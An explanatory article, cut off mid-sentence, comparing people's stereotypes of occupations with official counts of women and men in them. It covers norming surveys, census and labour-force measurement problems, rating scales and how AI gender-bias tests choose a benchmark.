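# Gender stereotypes of occupations compared with the actual share of women and men in them

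## What is compared: who does a job and how people picture it

Gender stereotypes of occupations are shared beliefs about which jobs are typical of women and which are typical of men. Psychologists measure these beliefs with surveys, while statistical offices count the women and men who work in each occupation. For some occupations, the two results differ widely.

*True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms* (Garnham, Doehren and Gygax, 2015) compared a survey of 281 English-speaking respondents with official British data. On average, the respondents thought that 45% of waiters were women, compared with 75% in figures from the Office for National Statistics. The share is similar in the United States, where women made up 69.8% of about 1.75 million waiters and waitresses in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual table *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race,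 and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*.

Part of the gap may come from the word "waiter". It used to be paired with "waitress", and Garnham and colleagues cite a Cambridge dictionary that defined a waiter as a man. If even a few respondents thought the question was only about male waiters, their answers would have lowered the average. The American category avoids this problem by naming both waiters and waitresses.

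Waiters are also a more extreme case than most, since impressions are only sometimes far off for a particular job. Freeland, Smith-Lovin and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived Occupational Gender Composition*, collected people's impressions of every occupation in the 2010 US census classification. They found that these impressions largely reflect the real composition of the workforce, though people underestimate the imbalance in the jobs most dominated by one gender.

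Much of the data on these beliefs was collected for research on reading. *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?* (Gygax, Garnham and Doehren, 2016) describes an experiment in which people read a sentence about nurses walking through a station, followed by one that mentioned men among them. Readers stumbled over the second sentence, but not when the walkers were musicians. The definition of "nurse" doesn't specify gender, so readers must have inferred it from their beliefs about nurses. To design experiments like this, researchers need to know beforehand which words people associate with women and which with men. They find out with a norming study, a survey that collects average ratings or estimates for a long list of words so that other studies can use them. One that Misersky and colleagues published in 2014 covers 422 English names of occupations and other social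 roles, and is the source of the 45% for waiters.

### Three questions about the same job

The *actual share of women* in an occupation is the percentage of its workers who are women, according to a census or labour-force survey. In the 2025 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the share is 3.1% for carpenters, 5.1% for firefighters, 42.9% for lawyers, 57.2% for bartenders and 87.3% for registered nurses. Each figure applies to one country, year and official job category, and may differ in another country or year. For a given country, year and category, the share is a matter of fact, whatever people think of the occupation.

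The *perceived share of women* is respondents' estimate of the percentage of women in an occupation. Misersky and colleagues had people answer on an 11-point scale from 0% to 100% women, in steps of ten, and averaged the answers for each word. *Norms on the Gender Perception of Role Nouns*, a later collection for Chinese, Finnish and Russian, treats such estimates as a reflection of the mental association between a role and a gender. They do reflect that association, but they are also guesses about a number, which can be right or wrong. Because the actual and perceived shares use the same unit, subtracting one from the other gives the *gap* for that occupation, which is 30 percentage points for British waiters.

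A *stereotype rating* is a score for how masculine or feminine a job seems to people. In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) asked a sample of 1,000 people representing the adult population of Hungary to rate jobs from 1 ("very masculine") to 6 ("very feminine"). About 200 of them rated carpenters, and 170 of those chose 1. Farkas and Németh then gave the stronger answers more weight and converted the ratings into a masculinity score, which was 98% for carpenters.

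That percentage summarises the respondents' answers and does not use workforce data. In the United States, 96.9% of carpenters are men, so the two figures look almost interchangeable, but the score measures how strongly a group of Hungarians associate the job with masculinity. A score of 80% would not have shown that the respondents underestimated how many carpenters are men, because nobody had asked them to estimate that.

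The difference matters most for jobs that are less one-sided than carpentry. Women are 62.7% of American pharmacists, but a person could know this and, without contradiction, see nothing feminine about dispensing medicines. One of the Hungarian respondents objected that "nowadays there are no longer jobs that are masculine or feminine". That is a sensible reply to a request for a rating, but it would not answer a question about how many carpenters are women.

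Researchers sometimes refer to perceived shares as stereotypes. Gygax and colleagues call the estimates from the 2014 survey "stereotype norms", although respondents gave perceived shares. *Can gender-fair language modify vocational representations?* (2026), a study of how the grammatical form of French job titles affects adolescents, does the same. It labels five occupations such as nursing "feminine-stereotyped", five such as butchery "masculine-stereotyped" and five such as pharmacy "gender-neutral", based on average perceived shares of 76%, 22% and 51% women. "Feminine-stereotyped" therefore means that people believe mostly women do the job. The survey behind those figures did not measure whether people also find the job feminine.

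### The people in a job and the traits it calls for

Ratings also leave unclear what people mean when they call a job masculine. They might be thinking of the men who do it, or of qualities, such as toughness or ambition, that they associate with men and believe the work requires.

Glick (1991), in *Trait-Based and Sex-Based Discrimination in Occupational Prestige, Occupational Salary, and Hiring*, distinguished an occupation's *sex type*, the ratio of men to women among its workers, from its *gender type*, the set of masculine or feminine personality traits that people link with it. Psychologists usually sort such traits into agentic ones, to do with assertiveness and getting things done, which people tend to ascribe to men, and communal ones, to do with caring for others, which people tend to ascribe to women. People outside the West also see some jobs as men's and others as women's. In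 *Gender at Work Across Nations*, a study with 1,918 participants from ten nations, people in every nation saw the 12 occupations studied as segregated by gender.

Sex type and gender type often agree. Most people paid to look after small children are women, and parents hope they will be patient and gentle, which are stereotypically feminine traits. The two types can also differ. Women are 28.5% of American paramedics, so the sex type is male, but Glick suggests that the job may need sympathy as much as decisiveness. Interior design has a female sex type, since women are 82.8% of American interior designers, but the people Glick surveyed linked the work with masculine traits.

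Sex type runs along a single line, because when workers are counted as either men or women, a larger share of one means a smaller share of the other. Masculine and feminine traits do not trade off in this way. A job may call for both, as Glick supposes of elementary school teaching, or for neither in particular, as with delivering mail. On a scale from "masculine" to "feminine", a respondent thinking about traits would have to put both of these jobs somewhere in the middle, and the scores would not distinguish them. Glick's more basic objection was that it is unclear whether people using such scales are responding to the traits or to the ratio of men to women, although he noted earlier work that suggested the ratio. The Hungarian scale from 1 to 6 is of this kind, so its scores have the same problem.

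### How things are and how they should be

Beliefs about jobs and gender can also be descriptive or prescriptive. A *descriptive* belief is about how things are, such as that most nurses are women. A *prescriptive* belief is about how things should be, such as that nursing is a suitable job for a woman. Some researchers add *proscriptive* beliefs, which hold that a job is unsuitable for women or for men. Census data can be used to test descriptive beliefs, but not the other two kinds. Someone who says that about 5% of American firefighters are women is correct, whether or not they want the figure to be higher.

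The 2014 norming study was meant to collect only descriptive beliefs. Respondents were asked for "what you think is the real proportion of men and women" and told that their view of gender equality was not of interest. It is hard to know how far they complied. Garnham and colleagues suggest that some may have avoided the ends of the scale to look open-minded, in which case views about how things should be would have affected answers about how things are. The Hungarian rating question leaves more room for this because it asks how masculine people consider a job to be. They can answer with a description, a preference or a mixture of the two, and the rating doesn't show which.

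People can hold beliefs about who should do a job even when researchers select that job by a purely descriptive measure. Kim, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *Stimulus Selection Based on Gender Ratios*, chose 36 occupations solely by their perceived share of women: 12 seen as mostly female, 12 as mostly male and 12 as balanced. One group of participants in New Zealand then named the attributes that someone in each job should have, and another group rated how important those attributes were. The answers pointed to beliefs that a role is appropriate for a given gender and also to beliefs that it is inappropriate.

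Gygax and colleagues point out that an accurate belief can still be harmful. If a whole society believes that mathematics is for men, girls may avoid it, and the belief that mathematicians are mostly men will then be accurate partly because people held it.

### Only two categories

All of these measures are limited because nearly all of the data cover only women and men. In the third quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status* put the number of employed men at 85.787 million and of employed women at 77.182 million. Apart from rounding, these add up to the total of 162.968 million, so the table has no row for workers who are neither. Similarly, on the usual survey scale, a respondent who answers "30% women" has also answered "70% men". Kim and colleagues had non-binary participants in both of their studies,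 three of 30 in one and five of 132 in the other, but they left out occupations dominated by people who are neither women nor men because researchers know too little about them. The share of men in a study is therefore whatever remains after subtracting the share of women, which is a result of how people collect the figures and may not be true of the workforce.

### Why tests of AI systems need these distinctions

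To judge whether a program is biased when it writes "he" or "she" for a nurse or an engineer, a tester has to compare its choice with a standard, which might be the actual share of women in the job, people's perceptions of it, or an even split. The verdict can depend on the standard. A system that always writes "she" for a nurse is about 13 points above the actual share of women among American registered nurses and 50 points above an even split. Hungarian uses one pronoun, "ő", for both women and men, so a translator working into English often has to pick a gender. When Farkas and Németh ran several hundred Hungarian job titles through Google Translate in April 2020, it produced "he" for a statistician, which is an error by the standard of the workforce because 73% of Hungarian statisticians were women. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares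 language models with the actual shares of women in the US in 2025. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tests image generators and compares the share of women in their pictures of scientists, 1% to 18%, with 48% in the American workforce. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) uses the word "stereotype" loosely, as the psychological studies do. It sorts occupations into female and male "stereotypes" with the help of labour statistics, so agreeing with a stereotype in that test means agreeing with who actually does the job. It also counts how often 22 language models write "they", which has no counterpart in the official statistics.

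## How the actual share of women in an occupation is measured

Statistical offices usually work out the actual share of women in an occupation from survey or census answers. Their decisions along the way can change the result by one percentage point or by forty.

### From an answer to a percentage

In the United States, the figures come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Interviewers ask what work each employed person does, and coders match the answer to one of several hundred occupations in an official classification. Someone who says "I frame houses" and someone who says "carpenter" should end up in the same category. Statisticians then scale the sample up to the whole population, add up the women and men in each occupation, and average the monthly figures over the year. The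 Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the total number of workers in each occupation and the percentage who are women. For 2025, it reported 216,000 photographers, of whom 50.7%, or about 110,000, were women.

Women were 47.1% of all employed Americans in 2025, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for single occupations cover almost the whole range from 0% to 100%:

| Occupation | Workers | Share of women |
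|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 1,063,000 | 3.5% |
| Truck drivers and driver/sales workers | 3,583,000 | 7.7% |
| Software developers | 2,254,000 | 20.3% |
| Chief executives | 1,802,000 | 33.0% |
| Retail salespersons | 2,661,000 | 47.0% |
| Photographers | 216,000 | 50.7% |
| Insurance sales agents | 618,000 | 52.4% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,766,000 | 59.1% |
| Elementary and middle school teachers | 3,511,000 | 79.2% |
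| Preschool and kindergarten teachers | 644,000 | 97.1% |

The decimal places make these figures look more exact than they are. With 163.5 million workers and 60,000 households, the survey reaches roughly one household for every 2,700 workers. The 121,000 bricklayers and stonemasons would therefore turn up in only about 44 of the households in a given month. Their published share of women is 0.0%, probably because the survey reached almost none of the women who do this work. A true share that rounds to 0.0% would mean fewer than about 60 women in the whole country. The Bureau also gives a share of 100.0% for the 113,000 skincare specialists, who surely include a few men.

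The federal government shutdown prevented data collection in October 2025, so the averages for that year cover eleven months. The Bureau warns that they are not strictly comparable with those for other years.

Official surveys can also give different shares for the same occupation because they count different people. The U.S. Department of Labor has published shares from the 2023 American Community Survey for people who work full-time, year-round. The Current Population Survey figures include part-time workers, who numbered 28.6 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If most part-timers in an occupation are women, its share of women will be lower in the Department of Labor figures than in the Current Population Survey figures.

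### Matching a job title to a category

Respondents in a norming study judge words, such as "zoologist", while statistical offices count people by occupational category. Researchers comparing the two therefore have to decide which category each word belongs to.

In Britain, the categories come from the Standard Occupational Classification. The 2020 version has 412 categories at its most detailed level, according to the government's *Taxonomy Evaluation Document SOC FINAL*. Garnham and colleagues used the 2010 version to find the actual share of women for as many as possible of the 422 words in the 2014 norming study. They looked up each word in the coding index, which lists job titles with their category numbers. They then combined the numbers of women and men in all the categories listed for that word, counting each category once, and calculated the share of women.

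This produced 230 of their 290 figures. For the others they used population statistics, other government websites, sports bodies such as the Football Association, academic papers and national news. They found no figures for the remaining 132 words. No one could have found figures for some of these, because Britain no longer has executioners and does not publish statistics on its spies.

Even when a word had a category, the category could be too broad. Zoologists come under "Biological scientists and biochemists", so the official figure for zoologists describes that whole group. "Author" matched two categories, one shared with translators and the other with programmers. "Manager" appeared in 1,336 job descriptions in 121 categories, and respondents are unlikely to have had all of those in mind. Garnham and colleagues marked a figure as questionable if the category seemed too broad or if the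 word matched more than ten categories.

The share of women in a broad occupational group can be a poor guide to their share in a particular job within it. In American data for 2025, women were 8.5% of construction managers and 79.6% of human resources managers, but 41.8% of workers in management occupations as a whole.

The broader the category, the more the differences between the occupations in it cancel out. Gabriel and Schmitz (2007), in *Gender differences in occupational distributions among workers*, divided the American workforce of 2001 into eight groups and described managerial, professional and sales work as almost evenly split between women and men. Women were 48% of sales workers in 2001 and 47.4% in 2025. But the 2025 group includes both travel agents, 86.2% of whom were women, and spare parts salespeople, 16.2% of whom were women. Very few people who picture a travel agent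 or a parts salesman are thinking of sales workers in general.

How a classification groups jobs can determine which sex appears to be in the majority. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts barbers, 17.7% of whom are women, separately from hairdressers, hairstylists and cosmetologists, 92.0% of whom are women. The second category has about five times as many people. If the Bureau merged the two, women would make up 80% of the combined category, and anyone who looked up "barber" would conclude that most barbers are women.

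Researchers who test AI systems against the American figures have to make the same choices. Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, looked up the share of women in 11 occupations for which an image generator had produced a picture of a woman. They matched "teacher" to elementary and middle school teachers, 79.2% of whom were women. Secondary school teachers would have given 56.5%, and preschool and kindergarten teachers 97.1%. The closest match for "newscaster" was a category that also includes news analysts, reporters and journalists, and there was no category for "cheerleader".

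### Numbers too small to publish

Kamali and colleagues also found categories for models and florists, but no percentages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out the percentage for any occupation with fewer than 50,000 workers. In 2025 it gave no percentage for actors, economists, fashion designers, mathematicians and many others. The same rule affected Farkas and Németh, who compared Google Translate's pronouns with American data for 2011 and were left with 239 usable categories.

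In the British table that Garnham and colleagues used, the Office for National Statistics gave no number where an occupation had very few women or very few men, only a note that it was "too small for reliable estimate". The researchers had to treat these missing numbers as zero, so the share of women came out as exactly 0% or 100% for 51 of their 290 figures. Only two other words had such extreme shares, and those were genuine because all admirals were men and all synchronised swimmers were women.

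The Office did not explain how small a number had to be for it to be left out. The lowest number it printed was 4,714, so Garnham and colleagues inferred that a missing number could be anything up to 4,713. How much this matters depends on the size of the occupation.

The table listed 6,305 male shoemakers but gave no number for women. If there were no women, their share was 0%. If there were 4,713, it was 4,713 ÷ (6,305 + 4,713), or 43%. The data are therefore consistent with both a trade with no women and one not far from an even split. The number of women was also missing for electricians, but there were 470,749 men. Adding 4,713 women raises the share only from 0% to 1%, so it is safe to say that nearly all British electricians were men.

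The same calculation applies to any occupation in that table with a missing number of women. If it has *m* men, the share of women is at most 4,713 ÷ (*m* + 4,713), which is below 5% only when there are more than about 90,000 men. For smaller occupations, treating the missing number as zero may be badly wrong, and the error carries over into the gap between perceived and actual shares. For example, if respondents thought 30% of shoemakers were women, they would appear to overestimate the share by 30 percentage points when the actual share is recorded as 0%. If the true share was 43%, they in fact underestimated it by 13 points.

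Garnham and colleagues marked 86 of their 290 figures as questionable because of missing numbers, poorly matching categories or, in one case, old data. They found that people's perceptions agreed better with the remaining figures. The American table gives no percentage for its 12,000 shoe and leather workers, which is less convenient for researchers than a zero but won't be mistaken for a measurement.

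### Other countries and other years

A census covers every household, so it can provide figures for occupations too small for a sample survey. Farkas and Németh took their Hungarian figures from the 2011 census, which covers 485 occupational categories. They linked the Hungarian categories to American ones through the International Standard Classification of Occupations, because the two countries classify occupations differently. Soldiers had no counterpart because the American figures leave out military occupations.

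The results for the two countries can differ widely. Women were 73% of statisticians in Hungary but 32.8% in the United States in 2025. Some of this difference may come from the data. The Hungarian figure is 14 years older, and the American one describes an occupation of 50,000 people, the smallest size for which the Bureau publishes a percentage. The categories may also differ in content, since the American table counts statistical assistants separately from statisticians. Coders in the two countries may also classify the same answer differently. *The importance of occupation coding quality*, a study of European surveys, reports that research on how coders classify jobs has mostly looked at one country at a time. These differences in the data seem unlikely to explain the whole 40-point gap, so the belief that most statisticians are men is probably correct for the United States but not for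 Hungary.

Shares also change over time. Women were 32% of American physicians and surgeons in 2005 and 34% in 2011, according to two Bureau of Labor Statistics publications, *Women in the professions* (2006) and *Women as a percent of total employed in selected occupations, 2011* (2012). The table for 2025 divides the profession into four categories and gives no overall figure. Women were 25.9% of surgeons and 41.7% of "other physicians", or about 41% of the two combined. The other two categories, emergency physicians and radiologists, have 44,000 members in total and are each too small for a published percentage. The share of women among all doctors was therefore between 39%, if all 44,000 were men, and 43%, if all were women. That is a rise of 5 to 9 percentage points since 2011, leaving aside sampling error.

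Changes over a year or two are less reliable. Fortune (2024) reported in February of that year that women made up 57.8% of American pharmacists, and the figure for 2025 was 62.7%. Pharmacy may be changing that fast, but the country has only 365,000 pharmacists, so the survey includes few of them and chance could explain part of the rise.

To track the share of women over longer periods, researchers first have to translate old occupational categories into new ones. The American Institute for Boys and Men, a research organisation, used a harmonised set of codes to follow American occupations over fifty years. It found large shifts in some and hardly any in others.

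A new classification can also introduce mistakes. When the Office for National Statistics (ONS) switched its surveys to the 2020 version of the British classification in January 2021, some answers ended up in the wrong category. The ONS (2022) estimated that the error had probably affected around half of the most detailed categories in data collected up to September 2022. In an earlier statement, it said that most individual answers were probably still correct and that the error did not affect the 2021 census. It published the corrected data in July 2023 with *Revision of miscoded occupational data in the ONS Labour Force Survey, UK* (2023). Anyone who used the original figures before then may have compared people's beliefs with an incorrect share.

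Repeating the British comparison today would require different data. The Office for National Statistics no longer publishes employment by occupation from the Labour Force Survey and now takes those figures from its Annual Population Survey, according to a notice on its *EMP09* page. It has also begun to revise the classification again. Its *Standard Occupational Classification 2020 (SOC2020) revision consultation*, updated in August 2026, includes plans to create new categories for job titles that have become much more common and to combine some existing ones. Reclassification could change the share of women that a researcher finds for a word, even if nobody in the occupation has changed jobs.

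## How stereotypes of occupations are measured

Researchers measure stereotypes of occupations by asking people what they think of a job or by timing how quickly they react to words connected with it. The score depends on the question, the labels on the scale and the people who answer.

### Ratings from masculine to feminine

Many later studies took their method from Shinar's *Sexual Stereotypes of Occupations* (1975), in which college students rated 129 occupations on a single scale from masculine to feminine. Beggs and Doolittle (1993) repeated the exercise with 142 students in *Perceptions now and then of occupational sex typing*. Koenig, Eagly and colleagues (2011) pooled seven studies of this type in *Are Leader Stereotypes Masculine?* and describe the scale as having seven points, from "very masculine" to "very feminine". Farkas and Németh describe it as running from 1 to 8, which seems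 less likely because an eight-point scale has no midpoint for neutral jobs.

Each occupation's score is the average of people's ratings. On a seven-point scale where 1 is "very masculine", an average of 2 is well towards the masculine end and an average of 4 is neutral. The average is 4 if everyone chose 4, but also if half chose 1 and half chose 7, so interpreting it requires a measure of how much people disagreed.

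Researchers have interpreted Shinar's results in different ways. White and White (2006), in *Implicit and Explicit Occupational Gender Stereotypes*, report that students thought some occupations required masculine traits and others feminine ones. Other researchers cite the study both for this explanation and for a second one, that people go by the proportion of women to men in the job. Glick objected to this ambiguity, which the averages alone can't resolve.

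According to Koenig and colleagues, critics also objected that a single scale treats masculinity and femininity as opposites, and the method then became less popular. One alternative is to have people rate a job on two separate sets of traits. In 22 studies, people rated leaders and managers on agentic traits such as "assertive" and "forceful" and on communal traits such as "affectionate" and "warm". The average agentic rating was 1.55 standard deviations higher than the communal one, a very large difference. In the seven studies with a single scale, leadership jobs such as mayor or office manager were rated 0.92 standard deviations to the masculine side of the midpoint.

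Both results show that people see leadership as masculine, but 1.55 doesn't indicate a stronger stereotype than 0.92, because the first is a distance between two scales and the second is a distance from a midpoint. Koenig and colleagues therefore analysed them separately. Neither figure is an estimate of how many managers are women.

### From "mostly female" to "mostly male"

Kennison and Trofe (2003), in *Comprehending Pronouns*, collected ratings to choose words for a reading experiment similar to the one about nurses in a station. *Norms on the gender perception of role nouns* (Misersky, Gygax and colleagues, 2014) describes how Kennison and Trofe obtained the ratings. Eighty English speakers judged how likely each of 405 nouns was to stand for a woman, a man or both, and the researchers stressed that they wanted the respondents' own opinions. The scale ran from 1 for "mostly female" to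 7 for "mostly male" for some respondents and the other way for others, with no apparent difference in the answers.

Kennison and Trofe used the averages to choose 32 words with a strong male stereotype and 32 with a strong female one. Participants then read pairs of sentences. The first was about someone such as an executive or a secretary, and the second had "he" or "she" as its subject. They took longer to read the words just after the pronoun when its gender did not fit the stereotype.

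The ratings therefore reflected something that affects how people read. For this purpose, though, they only had to identify words near the two ends of the scale. An error of half a point would hardly affect a decision about whether to include "secretary", but it would matter to someone who wanted to know what percentage of secretaries people believe to be women.

Other researchers have labelled their scales differently. Misersky and colleagues list studies in which the male end meant "typically male", "strongly male" or "extremely masculine". One of these studies used scales that ran in opposite directions for its two language groups, so a score of 10 was close to "strongly female" for English speakers but meant "strongly male" for Spanish speakers.

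### Estimates in percentages

Misersky and colleagues wanted a single procedure that researchers could use in any language. They replaced labels such as "mostly" with percentages in steps of ten. Their 422 English words came from earlier surveys, dictionaries and brainstorming. Because the list was for choosing experimental material, it also includes groups that are not occupations, such as babies, cat owners and chocolate lovers.

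The 281 English speakers were students at the University of Sussex in Brighton who took part for course credit. Of these, 238 were women and 42 were men, and the average age was 20. The estimate that 45% of waiters are women therefore comes mostly from young women at one university. The small number of men probably had little effect on the estimates, since women and men both gave an average of 44% women across all the words. It is harder to know whether older people, or people who never went to university, would have answered the same way.

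Each student saw only half of the list, so each word received about 140 answers. Some of the other languages had far fewer respondents. *Data From the NeFeLaE Project* (2026), which reuses many of the occupations, reports about 32 French speakers per word. They were all in Switzerland, where stereotypes may differ from those in France, and they answered more than a decade ago.

An average is more precise when more people answer. If individual answers typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points, the margin of error is about 3 points with 140 people and about 7 points with 32. With only 32 people, a word with an average of 55% women might have a true average below 50%.

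Each word appeared at both ends of the on-screen scale, as in "firefighters (women)" and "firefighters (men)". This format made respondents less likely to think the question about waiters covered only men. They could still have misunderstood, because the instructions used a separate word, "actresses", for an all-female group of actors.

The instructions, which Gygax and colleagues reprint, contain a more serious ambiguity. The researchers asked for the real proportion of women and men, but they also told respondents to click "100% women" if they "associate" a group exclusively with women, and to answer "as quickly as possible". A student who pictures a female nurse and clicks at once has followed these instructions, and so has one who tries to remember how many of the nurses on a hospital ward were men. The survey records both the first student's association and the second student's estimate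 as a percentage.

The layout also had a small effect. The English speakers' average was 45% women when "100% women" was on the left of the screen and 43% when it was on the right. That difference is too large to put down to chance, but it hardly changed the order of the words. Across all the languages, the rankings from the two layouts had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean an identical order. The layout could therefore matter when someone needs an exact figure for one occupation, but it matters very little for comparing which jobs people see as more female.

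### Turning a rating into a percentage

Vestewig and Stericker (1978), in *A caveat on the use of rating scales*, tested whether the type of scale affects the ratings. Their respondents rated 60 occupations on four scales: one from feminine to masculine, one for femininity alone, one for masculinity alone, and one for the percentage of each sex in the occupation. All four correlated highly among both men and women.

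Vestewig and Stericker warned that rating scales may give misleading results. Their respondents treated masculinity and femininity as two ends of one line, even when each had its own scale. In personality questionnaires, however, a person can score high on both, which shows that the two are not opposites in people.

The four scales are probably interchangeable for ranking occupations. A high correlation between two scales means that jobs with high scores on one tend to have high scores on the other, but the scores themselves can still be far apart. Suppose people estimate that men make up 35%, 50% and 65% of the workers in three jobs, and their ratings of the same jobs, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, are 20, 50 and 80. The ratings correlate perfectly with the estimates, but two of the three differ from them by 15 points.

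A high correlation is also easy to get from a list that includes both carpenters and nurses, since any sensible scale will put them far apart. The correlation can be high even when there is a good deal of disagreement about the jobs in between.

Some researchers who test AI systems nevertheless convert ratings into percentages. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten language models write stories about people in 106 occupations. They compared the share of male characters with American labour statistics and with Kennison and Trofe's ratings. To express the ratings in the same unit as the other figures, they used this formula:

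male association = (rating − 1) ÷ 6 × 100%

Subtracting 1 from each rating makes the scale start at 0, and dividing by 6, the distance between its ends, makes it finish at 1. A rating of 4 becomes 3 ÷ 6, or 50%, and a rating of 6 becomes 5 ÷ 6, or 83%, although nobody in the survey estimated that 83% of the workers in any job were men.

The formula converts a rating of 7 to 100% male, but that end of the scale was labeled "mostly male", which many people would apply to a job with 80% men. The formula also counts every step as 16.7 percentage points, although respondents may have been much more reluctant to go from 6 to 7 than from 4 to 5.

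The table shows how the result changes if "mostly male" means 90% or 75% men and "mostly female" means 90% or 75% women, with the steps still equal.

| Rating | "Mostly male" means 100%, as Chen and colleagues assume | "Mostly male" means 90% | "Mostly male" means 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 67% | 63% | 58% |
| 6 | 83% | 77% | 67% |
| 7 | 100% | 90% | 75% |

Men are 79.7% of American software developers. If people rated the job 6, they would appear to overestimate the share of men by about 4 percentage points under the first conversion, underestimate it by 3 points under the second, and underestimate it by 13 under the third. The same ratings could therefore make the stereotype look stronger or weaker than the actual imbalance.

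There is some justification for the conversion. Kennison and Trofe asked how likely a word was to stand for a man, and the chance that a randomly chosen carpenter is a man equals the share of men among carpenters. A respondent who reasoned this way would have had something very close to a perceived share in mind, but would still have had to express it on a scale without percentages. Other respondents may have understood the question quite differently.

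The effect of the conversion also depends on how researchers use the converted ratings. In one of their measures, Chen and colleagues subtract the benchmark from the share of male characters in each occupation and average the differences. Their averages imply that the converted ratings give a share of men 5.4 percentage points higher, on average, than the labour statistics. Some of that gap may reflect what people believe, but some may come from the formula or from comparing ratings published in 2003 with labour statistics from 2023.

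Chen and colleagues also compared the order of the occupations, from most female to most male. This comparison is much safer because the original ratings would give the same order as the percentages, as they would under any conversion that gives higher percentages to higher ratings.

### Coarse scales and cautious answers

Researchers who ask for percentages don't have to convert the answers, but the answers still aren't exact. On a scale with steps of ten, someone who thinks that 45% of waiters are women has to choose 40% or 50%. Much of this rounding error cancels out when they average many answers.

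Errors in individual answers do not cancel out at the ends of the scale. Gygax and colleagues give the example of a role in which 98% of the people are men. Respondents who are reluctant to answer "100% men" have to choose 90%, which is 8 points too low. No other answer can offset this by being 8 points too high, because the scale stops at 100%.

Reluctance to choose an extreme answer would put the average off by at most 10 points if every respondent knew the right figure and merely avoided the last point on the scale. It can't explain the 30-point gap for waiters, who are also nowhere near the end of the scale.

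Respondents may also give answers that they think will make them look fair-minded, which psychologists call *social desirability bias*. Garnham and colleagues suspected some respondents in the English survey of doing this. Researchers try to prevent it through their instructions. Misersky and colleagues, for example, told respondents that there were no right or wrong answers. Checking whether such assurances work is much harder. Misersky and colleagues removed 22 of their 1,663 original participants for not following the instructions, but they acknowledged that an online survey gives researchers little control over random or dishonest answers.

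Gabriel, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Norms on the Gender Perception of Role Nouns*, used the same questionnaire with Chinese, Finnish and Russian speakers. They looked for participants who gave the same or nearly the same answer to every word, and found none. Such a check detects someone who clicks without reading, but not someone who believes that 5% of plumbers are women and answers 20%. It would also exclude a person who sincerely answered 50% throughout, though such a person may be unlikely.

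### Reaction times

Researchers can also deal with cautious answers by measuring something that people find harder to control. In the *Implicit Association Test*, participants sort words on a computer as fast as they can, using two keys. In a typical version for occupations, they might press one key for male names and engineering words, and the other for female names and teaching words. The pairings then switch, so that engineering words share a key with female names. If participants are faster with the first pairing, researchers infer that they associate engineering more closely with men. The score is based on the difference in speed.

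White and White used the test for engineers, accountants and elementary school teachers. In ordinary ratings, people placed engineers at the masculine end of the scale, teachers at the feminine end and accountants in the middle. The test results matched the ratings for engineers and teachers, but accounting came out as more masculine in the test. White and White took this as a reason to doubt reports that stereotypes about such jobs were fading, since people may have changed their answers more than their associations.

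The ratings may still have been honest. A person can know that most American accountants are women and still associate the word with men. Such associations can come from years of exposure to other people's beliefs, even in someone who rejects those beliefs. The test also compares one category with another, so accounting should look more masculine next to teaching than next to engineering. The study included only one occupation from the middle of the scale, so it can't show how often tests and ratings disagree about such jobs.

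Smyth and Nosek (2015), in *On the gender–science stereotypes held by scientists*, found that the stereotypes scientists reported openly were in line with the ratio of women to men, while their implicit stereotypes were related to their scientific identity, or how much they saw themselves as scientists. This difference is another reason not to assume that the implicit test simply reveals what people hide in surveys.

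Reading experiments such as Kennison and Trofe's also measure speed, and they have the advantage that reading is an ordinary activity for participants. Gygax and colleagues report that studies using many different methods, including recordings of brain activity, have found that readers use gender stereotypes and have difficulty stopping, though some kinds of training help.

Researchers can't compare these timings directly with workforce data. If a reader pauses after "she" in a sentence about an executive, the pause suggests that they expected a man, but it doesn't show whether they believe that 60% or 95% of executives are men. To calculate a gap in percentage points, researchers have to ask people for percentages.

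## How large the gap is and what shape it has

Across 290 British occupations and other social roles, people's estimates of the share of women averaged 43%, and the actual shares averaged 44%. Garnham and colleagues, who matched words from the 2014 norming study with official data, also found that the roles people thought had a higher share of women usually did. They concluded that people are generally accurate at judging these ratios. However, the estimate for a typical role was off by roughly 20 percentage points.

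These findings are compatible. Averages and rankings can come out nearly right even when the estimates for most occupations are wrong.

### Averages, correlations and errors

Suppose people think women make up 30% of the workers in one job and 70% in another, when the true figures are 10% and 90%. The estimates and the true figures both average 50%, even though each estimate is off by 20 points. Equal averages only rule out an overall bias toward one sex, such as overestimating the share of men in every job.

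Misersky and colleagues noticed that their respondents' estimates averaged less than 50% women, and attributed this to male stereotypes being stronger than female ones. Garnham and colleagues offered the simpler explanation that the actual shares of women for the same words also average less than 50%, because most of the words are occupations and slightly more than half of British workers are men.

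The paper's main evidence for accuracy was the correlation between perceived and actual shares, which was 0.755 for all 290 words, 0.849 for the 205 with sound official figures and 0.273 for the 85 with doubtful ones. (The paper also gives the number of doubtful figures as 86, but one word would hardly change the result.) Faulty data would produce this contrast, since many of the doubtful figures describe a broader group than the one respondents had in mind. The higher correlation is probably the better measure of what respondents knew, although they may also have known less about some of the jobs that were hard to match to official figures.

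As with Vestewig and Stericker's rating scales, a high correlation doesn't mean that people's estimates are accurate. If people always guessed halfway between the actual share and 50%, their guesses would have a correlation of 1 with the actual shares, but they would be off by 20 points for a job with 10% women.

Some writers nevertheless treat a correlation as a measure of how often people are right. Nautilus' *Why did a major paper ignore evidence about gender stereotypes*, an essay that defends the accuracy of stereotypes, equates a correlation of 0.80 with being "right 90 percent of the time". The 90% comes from adding half the correlation to 50%, a conversion meant for sorting things into two equal groups. At best, it describes how often people would place a job in the correct half of a ranking, and they could do that for nine jobs out of ten while getting the share of women wrong for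 every job.

The size of the errors can be worked out from the standard deviations, which measure how widely each set of shares is spread around its average. Garnham and colleagues give them as 17 and 30 percentage points. Together with the correlation for all 290 words, they lead to a typical gap of

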